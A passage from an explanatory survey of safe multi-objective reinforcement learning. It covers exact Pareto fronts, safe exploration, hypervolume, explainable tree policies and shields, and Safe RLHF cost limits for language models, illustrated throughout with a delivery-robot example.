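Weights are also hard to interpret. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective with much larger values can dominate the sum even if its weight is small. The outcome doesn't change in proportion to the weight either. Doubling λ from 0.8 to 1.6 leaves the robot on Middle, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 halves its deliveries. A limit is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the harm.

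### Why the exact front consists of straight pieces

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so plotting every policy's return against its cost gives a polygon. The Pareto front is the part of the polygon's boundary where return can't increase without increasing cost. It consists of straight segments, and at least one deterministic policy achieves the return and cost at each corner.

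Neighbouring corners of the polytope usually differ in what the agent does in just one state. At a corner, the policy takes one action in each state, and the occupancy measure is zero for all other actions. Moving along an edge makes one of those zeros positive, so the agent randomises between two actions in one state and still takes a single action in every other state. The edge ends where the new action has completely replaced the old one.

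Li, Ju and Shroff prove this for discounted problems in which the agent has some chance of starting in any state. There are exceptions, but randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities would almost surely avoid them. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a similar result for averages per step. They assume that, under any given policy, the agent ends up moving among the same group of states wherever it starts.

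They also give a formula for the randomisation. To reach a point that gives weight b to one corner and 1 − b to its neighbour, the agent should follow the first corner's policy, on each visit to the state where they differ, with probability

α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in that state. If these are 20% and 10%, the halfway point requires the first policy's action on two thirds of visits.

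### Walking from corner to corner

The algorithm of Li, Ju and Shroff uses this structure to avoid comparing all deterministic policies:

1. Solve one ordinary MDP with any positive weights, which gives a corner of the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from this one in a single state, and discard those that another of these policies dominates.
3. Work out which edges and faces leading from the corner to the remaining policies lie on the front.
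4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at each new corner until none is left.

With only reward and cost, step 3 is simple. The robot chooses its route in a single state, so every route is one change away from every other. Switching from Fast to Middle loses ⅔ of a parcel per near-collision avoided, compared with 1.125 for Detour and 1.2 for Slow. Middle loses the least, so it is the next corner. From Middle, the loss per near-collision avoided is 2.5 parcels for Detour and 2 for Slow, so the walk goes to Slow and skips Detour.

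Joining the corners is harder with three or more objectives. Li, Ju and Shroff give an example with four states, three actions and three rewards in which the front includes an edge at one corner but none of the faces around that corner. A list of the corners alone would not show this.

Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor that must decide when to send readings over an unreliable channel. Sending more often lowers the receiver's error but uses more energy. The best policy at each corner of the Pareto front waits until the time since the last successful update reaches a threshold, then sends. Neighbouring corners have adjacent thresholds, so they can compute the whole front without solving any MDPs.

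Their example also shows that a sweep of weights can be wasteful. When 30% of transmissions succeed, one policy is optimal for every penalty per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so a sweep in steps of 10 would find it seven times.

### Problem sizes and running times

Li, Ju and Shroff tested whether their algorithm recovers the full front on problems with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and 3 rewards, and it found every face each time. With 8 states and 7 actions there are 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, deterministic policies, but the algorithm evaluates only 8 × 6 = 48 neighbours of each corner. Their plots show that the running time of an exhaustive search rose steeply with the number of actions, while their algorithm's remained manageable.

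The number of corners still limits the method. In further tests with three rewards, 10 to 50 states and 10 to 20 actions, the number of corners grew roughly in proportion to S³A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. At that rate, doubling the number of states would give eight times as many corners, each with twice as many neighbours. The time needed to evaluate each policy is proportional to S³, so it would also grow eightfold, and the total time spent evaluating policies would grow 128-fold.

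In the worst case, no algorithm can list the exact Pareto front in polynomial time, even with only two objectives. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) constructs two-objective problems with n states whose fronts have at least n^(c·log n) corners for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

An approximation of the front is often enough. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, choose each new set of weights from the points they have already found. For the robot, a very small λ gives Fast and a very large one gives Slow. The line between these two points has a slope of 1.2, and solving with λ = 1.2 gives Middle. The lines joining Middle to the other two points have slopes of 2 and ⅔. Solving with these values of λ finds nothing better, so the front is complete after five solves.

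Value iteration solves each weighted problem by improving its estimate of each state's value step by step. In the reported benchmarks, it was up to 150 times faster than earlier methods based on linear programming and handled models more than ten times larger.

*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) reports results on much larger models. Its baseline, which treats the model as one piece, could build models with millions of states in seconds and analyse them in minutes, but ran out of memory above about 10⁸ states. Splitting the model into components and approximating a Pareto front for each made it possible to analyse larger models. Computing these fronts exactly was "not competitive at all" on any benchmark.

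The accuracy of such an approximation needs checking. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the error in the final answer stayed below 0.0008. Loosening the tolerance to 0.01 made the analysis only two to three times faster and raised the error to 1 on one benchmark.

Adding objectives also increases computation time. For long-run averages, *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives an approximation whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, but exponential in the number of objectives.

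### Learning a front with one network or many

All of these methods need a complete model. Without one, developers have to learn the policies from experience, and they can train either a separate network for each point on the front or one network for all of it.

Training a separate network for each point on the Pareto front is simple with existing algorithms, but every extra point requires another training run. Starting each run from a policy trained with similar weights on reward and safety reduces the training needed. Some methods instead adjust the direction of each policy update so that the policy moves along the front.

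A single network can take the weights as an additional input and learn to behave differently for each setting. The cost limit can also serve as an input, as the budget does in Sauté RL. The owner can then change the setting without retraining. However, the network must still be trained on many settings, and Li, Ju and Shroff note that covering them becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

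Averaging the parameters of two networks, one trained for reward and one for safety, is known to give optimal results if each objective is a quadratic function of the parameters. Li, Ju and Shroff consider this condition too restrictive for general MDPs.

Learned fronts also lack the guarantees of exact ones. If a network can't represent mixtures of policies, its front may have dents, like the one at Detour. Policies in a dent don't maximize any weighted sum of reward and safety, so a learner trained only on weighted sums tends to miss them.

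### Searching for the front without breaking a limit

Tracing a Pareto front of reward and safety means training some policies that cause a lot of harm. Constrained smooth Tchebycheff reinforcement learning (CSTRL) avoids this by keeping the safety limits fixed and tracing the trade-off between several rewards within them. For the delivery robot, the rewards might be parcels delivered and battery life, with a fixed limit on near-collisions. Li, Shu and colleagues published CSTRL in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026).

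Deleting the unsafe policies from an unconstrained front would not give the same result as computing the front from the safe policies alone. Suppose Fast, an unsafe route, is the best for both parcels and battery life. It is then the only point on the unconstrained front, and deleting it leaves nothing, although the owner could still choose among the safe routes.

CSTRL starts with a policy that the designer knows to be strictly within the limits, and whose costs the designer also knows. In each episode, the algorithm updates a candidate policy using optimistic estimates of reward, which encourage exploration. It then works out the highest cost U that the candidate could plausibly have. If U exceeds the limit d, the agent follows the known safe policy, with cost c₀, with probability

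ψ = (U − d)/(U − c₀),

and otherwise follows the candidate. The expected cost is then at most (1 − ψ)U + ψc₀, which equals d. For a robot with a limit of 2 that knows Slow is safe, a candidate with up to 5 near-collisions gives ψ = 60%.

With high probability, every policy that CSTRL runs and the final policy meet the limits. But the paper measures violations by expected cost, which averages over the random choice of policy at the start of each episode. In the example, the robot could have "zero constraint violation" even if, on 40% of shifts, it followed a policy with five expected near-collisions.

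The final policy's shortfall, measured on the smooth Tchebycheff objective, shrinks like 1/√T over T episodes. For a limit on the total cost of an episode, the main term of the bound is, without constants and logarithms,

H⁵ S^(3/2) √(A/T) / s²,

where H is the number of steps per episode and s = d − c₀ is the slack of the known safe policy. Halving the slack makes the bound four times larger, and making up for that takes 16 times as many episodes. In the earlier bounds for a final policy with no violation, halving the slack only quadrupled the data needed. Some of the difference may come from the proof, since these are upper bounds.

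CSTRL must explore again whenever the preference between rewards changes. A second version explores safely once and can then compute a policy for any preference from the same data, so it can trace the Pareto front without further risk. Its shortfall shrinks like 1/√T + 1/√K, where K is the number of planning steps.

The paper also covers cases where the designer knows less in advance. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the agent can run that policy until it has measured them, and it meets the limits throughout. If the designer knows only that some strictly safe policy exists, the agent may break the limits while looking for it, but the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't grow with T. All versions assume finitely many states and actions. The main text contains proofs but no experiments, so how much reward CSTRL gives up in practice is an open question.

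### Measuring a front by its area

Researchers often summarise a front in one number, the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the region that the policies dominate, up to a reference point worse than all of them. For the robot's four single routes and a reference point of 0 parcels and 6 near-collisions, the area splits into strips:

| Near-collisions allowed | Best route | Parcels | Area |
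|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Slow | 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 | Detour | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 to 5 | Middle | 8 | 24 |
| 5 to 6 | Fast | 10 | 10 |

The total hypervolume is 43.5. A search that used only weighted sums would miss Detour and reach 42. If the robot may randomise, the straight segments between the corners raise the hypervolume to 49.

The reference point can decide which method looks better. Suppose one method finds Slow, Detour and Middle, while another finds only Middle and Fast. The reference point again has 0 parcels:

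| Near-collisions at the reference point | Slow, Detour and Middle | Middle and Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41.5 | 34 |
| 12 | 89.5 | 94 |

Moving the reference point from 6 to 12 near-collisions reverses the ranking, because the two extra parcels that Fast delivers then add more area. An owner whose limit is 2 near-collisions can't use Fast and might put the reference point at that limit. The areas are then 9.5 and 0. But Middle, the best route within the limit, adds nothing to either set's area, because it lies exactly on the limit.

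### Noise that looks like a trade-off

An experimental front can also contain points that differ only by chance. Tetteh and Fleming's five racetrack runs differed only in the random seed, and the run with the highest return also had the highest cost. Neither this run nor the one with the lowest cost can dominate the other, so a plot of the five runs would show a front of at least two points.

Selecting the best results adds a bias. Suppose ten runs all produce a robot that delivers 8 parcels on average, and measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 parcels. The best of the ten will appear to deliver about 8.8. A method with more runs will therefore tend to look better, and adding a run can never lower its hypervolume.

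The same bias affects safety. Suppose 20 policies each have a true cost of 2.2, above a limit of 2, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Someone who picks the best policy that appears to meet the limit will almost certainly get one that exceeds it. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes would usually reveal the violation.

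Averaging over seeds reduces noise but can hide what individual robots do. If half of a method's runs end on Slow and half on Fast, they average 7 parcels and 2.5 near-collisions. No robot from these runs behaves that way, and Middle dominates the average.

If different seeds really do produce different policies, the best run may be as good as it looks, and an owner could use it, but it is weak evidence of what the next training run will produce. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of runs and reports the spread of results for each setting.

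### Fixing the limit first or seeing the front first

Even with an exact front, the choice of point depends on how many parcels the owner would give up to avoid a near-collision. Middle is the right choice for an owner who would give up between ⅔ of a parcel and 2 parcels, while one who would give up five should choose Slow. The bend in the front at Middle only shows where the number of parcels given up per near-collision avoided changes, so it doesn't make Middle the best compromise for every owner.

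Hayes and colleagues argue that decision-makers should see the available trade-offs before choosing one. Engineers usually set a weight for each objective, watch what the agent does and adjust the weights until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", because an acceptable policy may be far from the best one available. It also leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to others. For a reservoir, the government should decide how to balance flood risk against irrigation, but it can't judge that trade-off without seeing the alternatives.

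Hayes and colleagues give the example of controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. An early study combined the two aims into a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later study found better policies by trying several ways of combining them. Hayes and colleagues add that people change their minds, and that an owner with a stored set of policies can switch to another without retraining.

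These arguments are stronger against hand-tuned weights than against limits. A government can understand a limit on flood risk without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. But it may still choose a bad limit if it doesn't know how much irrigation the limit will sacrifice, and the Pareto front shows this.

Li, Shu and colleagues argue for explicit safety limits. If safety is only one of several objectives, whether the final policy is safe depends on how someone chooses to weigh them. Setting the limit first also avoids the harm of training policies that exceed it, which matters most when the agent learns in the real world. An owner who sees how many more parcels are delivered for each additional near-collision has a reason to loosen the limit, while pedestrians bear the risk.

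The case for fixing a cost limit first is strongest when the harm falls on people who have no say in the decision. The designer can still trace the front below that limit, where every policy is permitted.

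## Explainability as a third objective

Two policies that deliver the same number of parcels with the same number of near-collisions count as equally good on a Pareto front of reward and safety, even if an inspector could read one in five minutes and the other is a neural network with a million parameters. Explainability, or how well a person can understand why the agent acts as it does, can be added as a third objective.

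Developers pursue it in two ways. They can restrict the agent to policies that people can read, such as small decision trees, which may lower its reward. Or they can leave the policy alone and add an explanation of it, which costs no reward but may be inaccurate. (For readable reasoning in language models, which raises problems of its own, see the next section.)

### Size, fidelity and prediction

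A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the nearest pedestrian is within 3 metres. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives an action. The usual measure of a tree's explainability is its size, counted in leaves or in nodes (tests and leaves together).

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure a policy's size in two ways. They rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, then use the code's running time to estimate the effort of working out a single action and its length in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

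The policy that makes a single action easiest to work out may not be the easiest to read in full. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a person needs only 10 tests to find an action but would have to read 1,023 tests to know the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues print a policy for a car that must climb out of a valley. Its three weighted sums fit in about ten lines, but working out each action takes 12 arithmetic operations and 2 comparisons.

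An explanation that is separate from the policy can also be wrong. Fidelity measures how well the two agree, for example by the share of steps on which the agent does what the explanation predicts. A tree with one leaf, "always take Fast", is as small as a tree can be, but its fidelity is 25% if the robot takes Fast on one shift in four.

A more direct test is to show people the explanation and ask them about the agent. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) measured both fidelity and human understanding. The method draws an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, labelled with estimates of future reward and risk, and each arrow is an action the agent takes in those states.

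In the study, agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced harmful actions on them. One agent had no protection. Two (AdvExRL and RRL-MF) had a separate safety policy that took over in risky states, and one (SQRL) had learned the task and safety together. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

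| Agent | Actions that match the graph | Correct answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no protection | 42.8% | 60.4% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 72.2% |

People understood the unprotected agent least, although the graph matched its actions best. One reason may be that fidelity is measured over every step, while the questions were about risky moments and the final outcome. Participants had also watched videos of the agents, which may have helped them more than the graph did.

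Two tests of human understanding also gave conflicting results. Participants who saw only the reward and risk estimates for single steps answered 74% of the questions about the AdvExRL agent correctly, but only 40% of them could tell that it was safer than the unprotected agent. Each group had only 30 people, so 40% is consistent with guessing, which would give 50%.

Small groups also limit what the study can show about the explanations. Adding the reward and risk estimates to a plain graph raised accuracy on protected agents from 73.7% to 77.4%, or about ten more correct answers out of 270. It made no difference for unprotected agents.

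### What a readable policy gives up

Most work on tree policies starts from a trained neural network and trains a tree to imitate it. The simplest version records what the network does and fits a tree to the recordings. This often fails because a tree that makes one mistake can end up in states that the network never visited, which the recordings don't cover. DAgger, an older method, therefore runs the tree and records what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches.

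In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues added weights to this procedure. A state's weight is the network's estimate of the return from that state, minus its estimate of the return after the worst available action. The tree then uses its few leaves mainly on states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. But if near-collisions are a separate cost, not part of the reward, a state where the wrong action hits someone without delaying a parcel gets almost no weight.

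Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 small policies with these methods, including trees, weighted sums and small neural networks. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the original network. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse on average. No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task, and a more readable policy sometimes received more reward than a less readable one.

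*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) measured how reward changes as a tree shrinks, starting with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Converting the network to a tree left a simulated swimmer's return unchanged at 355, but reduced a running robot's from 8,898 to 5,023 and a walking robot's from 3,917 to 1,815. The two robots therefore lost about half of their reward even with a tree far too large to read in full.

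Their pruning method counts how often the agent visits each part of the tree and removes the least visited parts. It then runs the smaller tree and undoes the cut if reward has fallen too far. On most tasks reward declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. On a task in which a spacecraft has to land, the decline was less orderly:

| Leaves | Reward (± spread) |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
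| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves earned more reward than the one with 116, so it dominates the larger tree on size and reward. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fit quirks of the training data. The difference in reward could also be due to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations over episodes, chance could easily produce a gap this large with 10 test episodes per tree, but probably not with 100.

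This kind of pruning could be dangerous for a robot whose safety depends on rare events. The branch that makes the delivery robot brake for a child might be used once in a thousand shifts. It would be among the first candidates for removal, and removing it wouldn't lower the number of parcels delivered. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited branches are essential, but their safeguard checks only reward. An owner would also have to check cost, over enough shifts for the rare event to occur.

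Pruning an existing tree may also miss a better small one. *SPOT* (2025), which concerns methods for optimising tree policies directly, explains why the search is hard. Growing a tree one test at a time, as is usual, can produce a tree arbitrarily far from the best one. Fitting a tree to recorded actions isn't enough either, because changing one leaf changes which states the agent reaches later.

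When a full model of the environment is available, a program can search for a good tree of limited depth. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) compares such a program, dtPaynt, with dtControl, which converts a known optimal policy into a tree. On one model, dtPaynt's tree was 38 times smaller than dtControl's. On two others, dtPaynt reached the optimal value but with a larger tree. Where a good tree needed more than eight levels of tests, dtPaynt found no tree that came close to the optimal value.

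These results suggest that making a policy smaller often reduces reward only slightly at first, but reduces it a lot below a certain size, which depends on the task. None of these comparisons measured harm separately from reward.

### Explaining the shield and leaving the policy alone

If people mainly want to know why an agent is safe, the policy may not need to be readable. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) explain the shield instead. A shield is usually a large table of the actions permitted in each state, and is no easier to read than a neural network. A single decision tree for the whole table is often still too large, so they split it into a hierarchy.

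The tree at the top sorts states into four categories, using the risk of each action as the shield computes it:

| Category | Meaning | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is below the risk threshold | Everything |
| Critical | Some actions are above it | Only those below it |
| Dangerous | Every action is above it | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The violation has already happened | Nothing |

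Each critical or dangerous leaf of this tree leads to a local tree that gives the permitted actions. The user can also ask for a tree showing what could happen if the agent took a particular blocked action and then behaved as safely as possible. The algorithm builds this tree by adding the most likely paths to harm until their combined probability exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a car is 4 metres from an obstacle and a passenger asks why it can't keep its speed. The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. When the distance is below 5 metres, the local tree allows only braking. The tree of consequences shows that keeping its speed would put the car 2 metres from the obstacle after one step, too close for braking to prevent a violation.

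Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a highway with other cars, among other tasks. Tree sizes here are in nodes; a tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves.

| Highway task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for everything | Top tree | Average local tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
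| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The hierarchy helped most where a single tree was large. In the last row, a person would read about 100 nodes for one situation instead of 555. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this row, just under 70 and 36. With fixed speeds, the hierarchy did not reduce the number of nodes to read. Average tree sizes can also mislead, because with two lanes and variable speed, one local tree had 81 nodes and the rest were small.

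The size of a tree depends heavily on which tests it may use. The designers supplied some of the tests. One is the distance left before a violation if the car accelerates, which combines the positions and speeds of two cars in one number. Such a test can replace many simpler ones, but the reader has to understand the formula behind it. Rieder and colleagues report that one more specialised test would have shrunk the largest top tree drastically.

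The layout of the hazards also affects tree size. On a frozen lake with holes, trees stayed small when holes covered 4% of the grid but grew with grid size when holes covered 20%, because nearby holes interact and make critical states harder to tell from dangerous ones.

The extra computation is modest. On a laptop, the highway shields took 0.1 to 50 seconds to compute and the top trees took 1.3 to 17.4 seconds. A local tree took about 1 to 4 seconds on average. A car at 25 metres per second travels up to 100 metres in that time, so an explanation computed on demand would arrive after the event.

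The trees describe the permitted actions without changing them, so any effect on reward comes from the shield, not the explanation. On the frozen lake, agents with a shield learned to reach the goal, while agents without one stayed near the start to avoid the holes. The comparison used five training runs, and falling into a hole lowered the reward, so it can't show how much reward an agent that has learned the task well loses because of the shield.

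The trees reproduce the shield's classification exactly, including its errors. With three lanes and variable speed, shielded agents crashed a few times because the model of the highway was slightly wrong. An exact tree would classify some of the actions that led to those crashes as safe.

The trees also do not explain which permitted action the agent will choose. In a safe state every action is permitted, and the neural network alone decides which to take. The trees may therefore satisfy an inspector who wants to know whether the robot can hit someone, but they do not help a pedestrian predict which way it will turn. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work.

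### Tracing a trade-off to behaviour

A different question is which parts of an agent's behaviour serve which objective. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, answer it by removing one behaviour at a time:

1. Run a trained policy and cut the recordings into overlapping stretches of 20 steps.
2. Group similar stretches into clusters, each of which should correspond to a type of behaviour.
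3. Train one new policy to imitate all the recordings.
4. For each cluster, train another policy on the recordings without that cluster, and compare its returns with those of the full imitator.

Their tasks involve speed, energy use and distance, with no safety objective, though the method could treat near-collisions the same way. These are the results for a two-legged runner that gives equal weight to speed and saving energy:

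| Recordings used | Return for speed | Return for saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing cluster 0 raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for energy by 15%. This makes sense because images of the cluster show small, slow hops. Removing cluster 2, which contains long, fast strides, had the opposite effect. Cluster 1 is harder to explain because it also contains long, fast strides, yet removing it made the runner faster.

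Rajapakse and colleagues rank clusters by a score that is high when the two objectives move in opposite directions. The score is |w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₂|, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the relative losses in the two returns and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. A behaviour that helps both objectives equally therefore scores close to zero. For example, a four-legged robot rewarded for distance along two axes had a cluster of fast diagonal running. Removing this cluster lowered both returns by 13% to 14%, but its score was only 0.004.

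The imitators can also differ from the policy they are supposed to explain. In one setting of a swimming task, the original policy had a speed return of 51 and the full imitator had 70, a difference of 36%. Removing a cluster changed the imitator's return by at most 28%, less than that difference, so it is hard to tell whether a result describes the original policy. The method also requires another training run for every cluster.

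### The delivery robot with three objectives

The delivery robot shows what happens when the owner limits the size of the policy itself. Suppose that the robot needs a decision tree to drive each route, and that Middle needs the largest because the robot meets pedestrians there in many different situations:

| Route | Parcels | Near-collisions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 20 |
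| Detour | 5.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 3 |

When near-collisions are limited to 2, adding a 10-leaf limit rules out Middle. The best single route is then Detour, which delivers 5.5 parcels instead of Middle's 8.

A robot that may randomise can do better by using Fast on one shift in four and Detour on the rest. It then averages ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5.5 = 6.625 parcels and ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2 near-collisions. An inspector has to read both trees, which have 8 leaves in total. Detour is useful again because the coin flip between Slow and Middle that dominated it needs 23 leaves.

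Reward and cost are summed over the steps the agent takes, but tree size counts every leaf equally, whether the robot uses it on every shift or once a year. If the robot takes Fast on 1% of shifts and Detour on the rest, its expected near-collisions rise only from 1 to 1.04, but its tree grows from 5 leaves to 8. A limit on total leaves can therefore exclude a blend of two policies that each meet the limit, so the proof that V* is concave no longer applies.

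With at most 5 leaves, for example, the robot can't mix any two routes. It delivers 5.5 parcels under a limit of 1, still 5.5 under a limit of 3, and 10 under a limit of 5. If the curve were concave, the robot would deliver at least 7.75 under a limit of 3.

An owner could restore concavity by limiting the average number of leaves per shift. With a limit of 10, the robot could mix Fast, Middle and Detour and deliver about 7.1 parcels. But an inspector would then have to read 28 leaves, so the average would not measure what the owner cares about.

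A front with three objectives is a surface, which is hard to read from a picture. It is easier to fix one objective and look at the other two. Fixing the size at 10 leaves shows how much reward readability costs at each level of safety:

| Limit on near-collisions | Parcels, any size | Parcels, at most 10 leaves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.625 | 1.375 |
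| 3 | 8.67 | 7.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring a readable policy doesn't reduce reward at the loosest or strictest limit, where the best policy happens to be simple. The loss is largest at the limit where Middle would be the best choice. Researchers who tested only those two extremes would wrongly conclude that readability never reduces reward.

Fixing the limit at 2 near-collisions instead shows what each additional leaf is worth:

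| Leaves allowed | Best policy | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slow | 4 |
| 5 | Detour | 5.5 |
| 6 | Fast on 40% of shifts, otherwise Slow | 6.4 |
| 8 | Fast on 25% of shifts, otherwise Detour | 6.625 |
| 20 | Middle | 8 |

Between 8 and 20 leaves, a larger tree gains nothing. A designer can't find every row of this table with the common method of subtracting a fixed penalty per leaf. The mixture of Fast and Detour beats the mixture of Fast and Slow only if the penalty is below 0.1125 parcels per leaf, and it beats Middle only if the penalty is above about 0.1146. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the designer would have to set the leaf limit directly to find this mixture.

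Finally, the owner can fix the reward by requiring at least 6 parcels. The fewest possible near-collisions is then 5 with 3 leaves, 1.67 with 6, 1.44 with 8, and 1 with 23. At this reward level, a more complicated policy makes pedestrians safer, so they bear the added risk if the owner insists on a very simple one.

A limited search found no published experiment that varies reward, safety and explainability together and maps the Pareto front among them. A 2019 paper by Pranav Ashok and colleagues on "safe, optimal and small strategies" may be an exception, since its title covers all three aims. Rieder and colleagues report results for all three on the same tasks, but they explain one shield per task and don't vary the risk threshold to see how tree size and reward respond. Shefin and colleagues measured success, safety and human understanding for the same three protected agents. The AdvExRL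 agent was the safest under attack and also the best understood, which suggests that safety and explainability need not conflict, but three agents are too few to trace a front.

Such an experiment would be demanding but feasible. Five cost limits, five tree sizes and five seeds would take 125 training runs per task, and researchers would also have to test with people whether the smaller trees were easier to understand.

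## Safety constraints and lost capability in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of one. Developers often refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. To limit harm in the same way, developers also need a cost model, which predicts how harmful a response is.

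### Two scores and a multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators compared responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

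The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model R, which assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

The harm comparisons train a cost model C in the same way, and the safety labels set its zero point, so that harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below. A cost of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that the response is harmful.

The language model then maximises average reward while keeping average cost within a limit, and the Lagrangian method adjusts λ as it does for a robot. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for using the average, and adds that training three models takes a lot of memory and computation.

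Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model π₀. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the best policy for a given λ then chooses response y to prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β).

Suppose that the original model gives a harmful answer half the time, with R = 2 and C = 2, and otherwise refuses, with R = 0 and C = −2. With β = 1, the best policies are:

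| λ | Chance of the harmful answer | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.24 | −1.52 |

The penalty removes the ties between policies seen in the delivery robot example, so each λ has exactly one best policy. In theory, a developer who guessed the right λ and never changed it would get the same model as one who adjusted it during training.

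Dai and colleagues nevertheless found that adjusting λ worked better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The best fixed weight may have fallen between the ones they tried, or changing λ may have helped training get closer to the optimum. Changing λ can also cause oscillation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a method intended to dampen it.

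Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53% to 2.5% on the evaluation prompts. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains don't rule out a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. Alpaca had learned to follow instructions but had no training on human preferences, so it started well short of the Pareto front and could improve on both objectives.

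Chittepu and colleagues come closer to measuring the trade-off. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several responses and picks the one with the highest R − λC. Raising λ lowers the average cost, so varying λ traces the same kind of curve as varying the limit. On two models with 3 billion parameters, values of λ below the calibrated one led to average costs above the limit, and values above it reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. For the Llama model, the calibrated value was 0.6, and raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness but lowered harm only marginally.

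These results come from learned reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same Llama model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, its scores hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Their explanation is plausible, but the learned models may also be detecting differences that matter little to a reader.

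### What an average over prompts leaves unprotected

No shift of the delivery robot had a negative cost, so a limit on average cost at least restricted how often a shift could go badly. In Safe RLHF, a very safe response has a large negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their example is a model with a cost of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another. Its average cost is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero, although half of its responses are unsafe.

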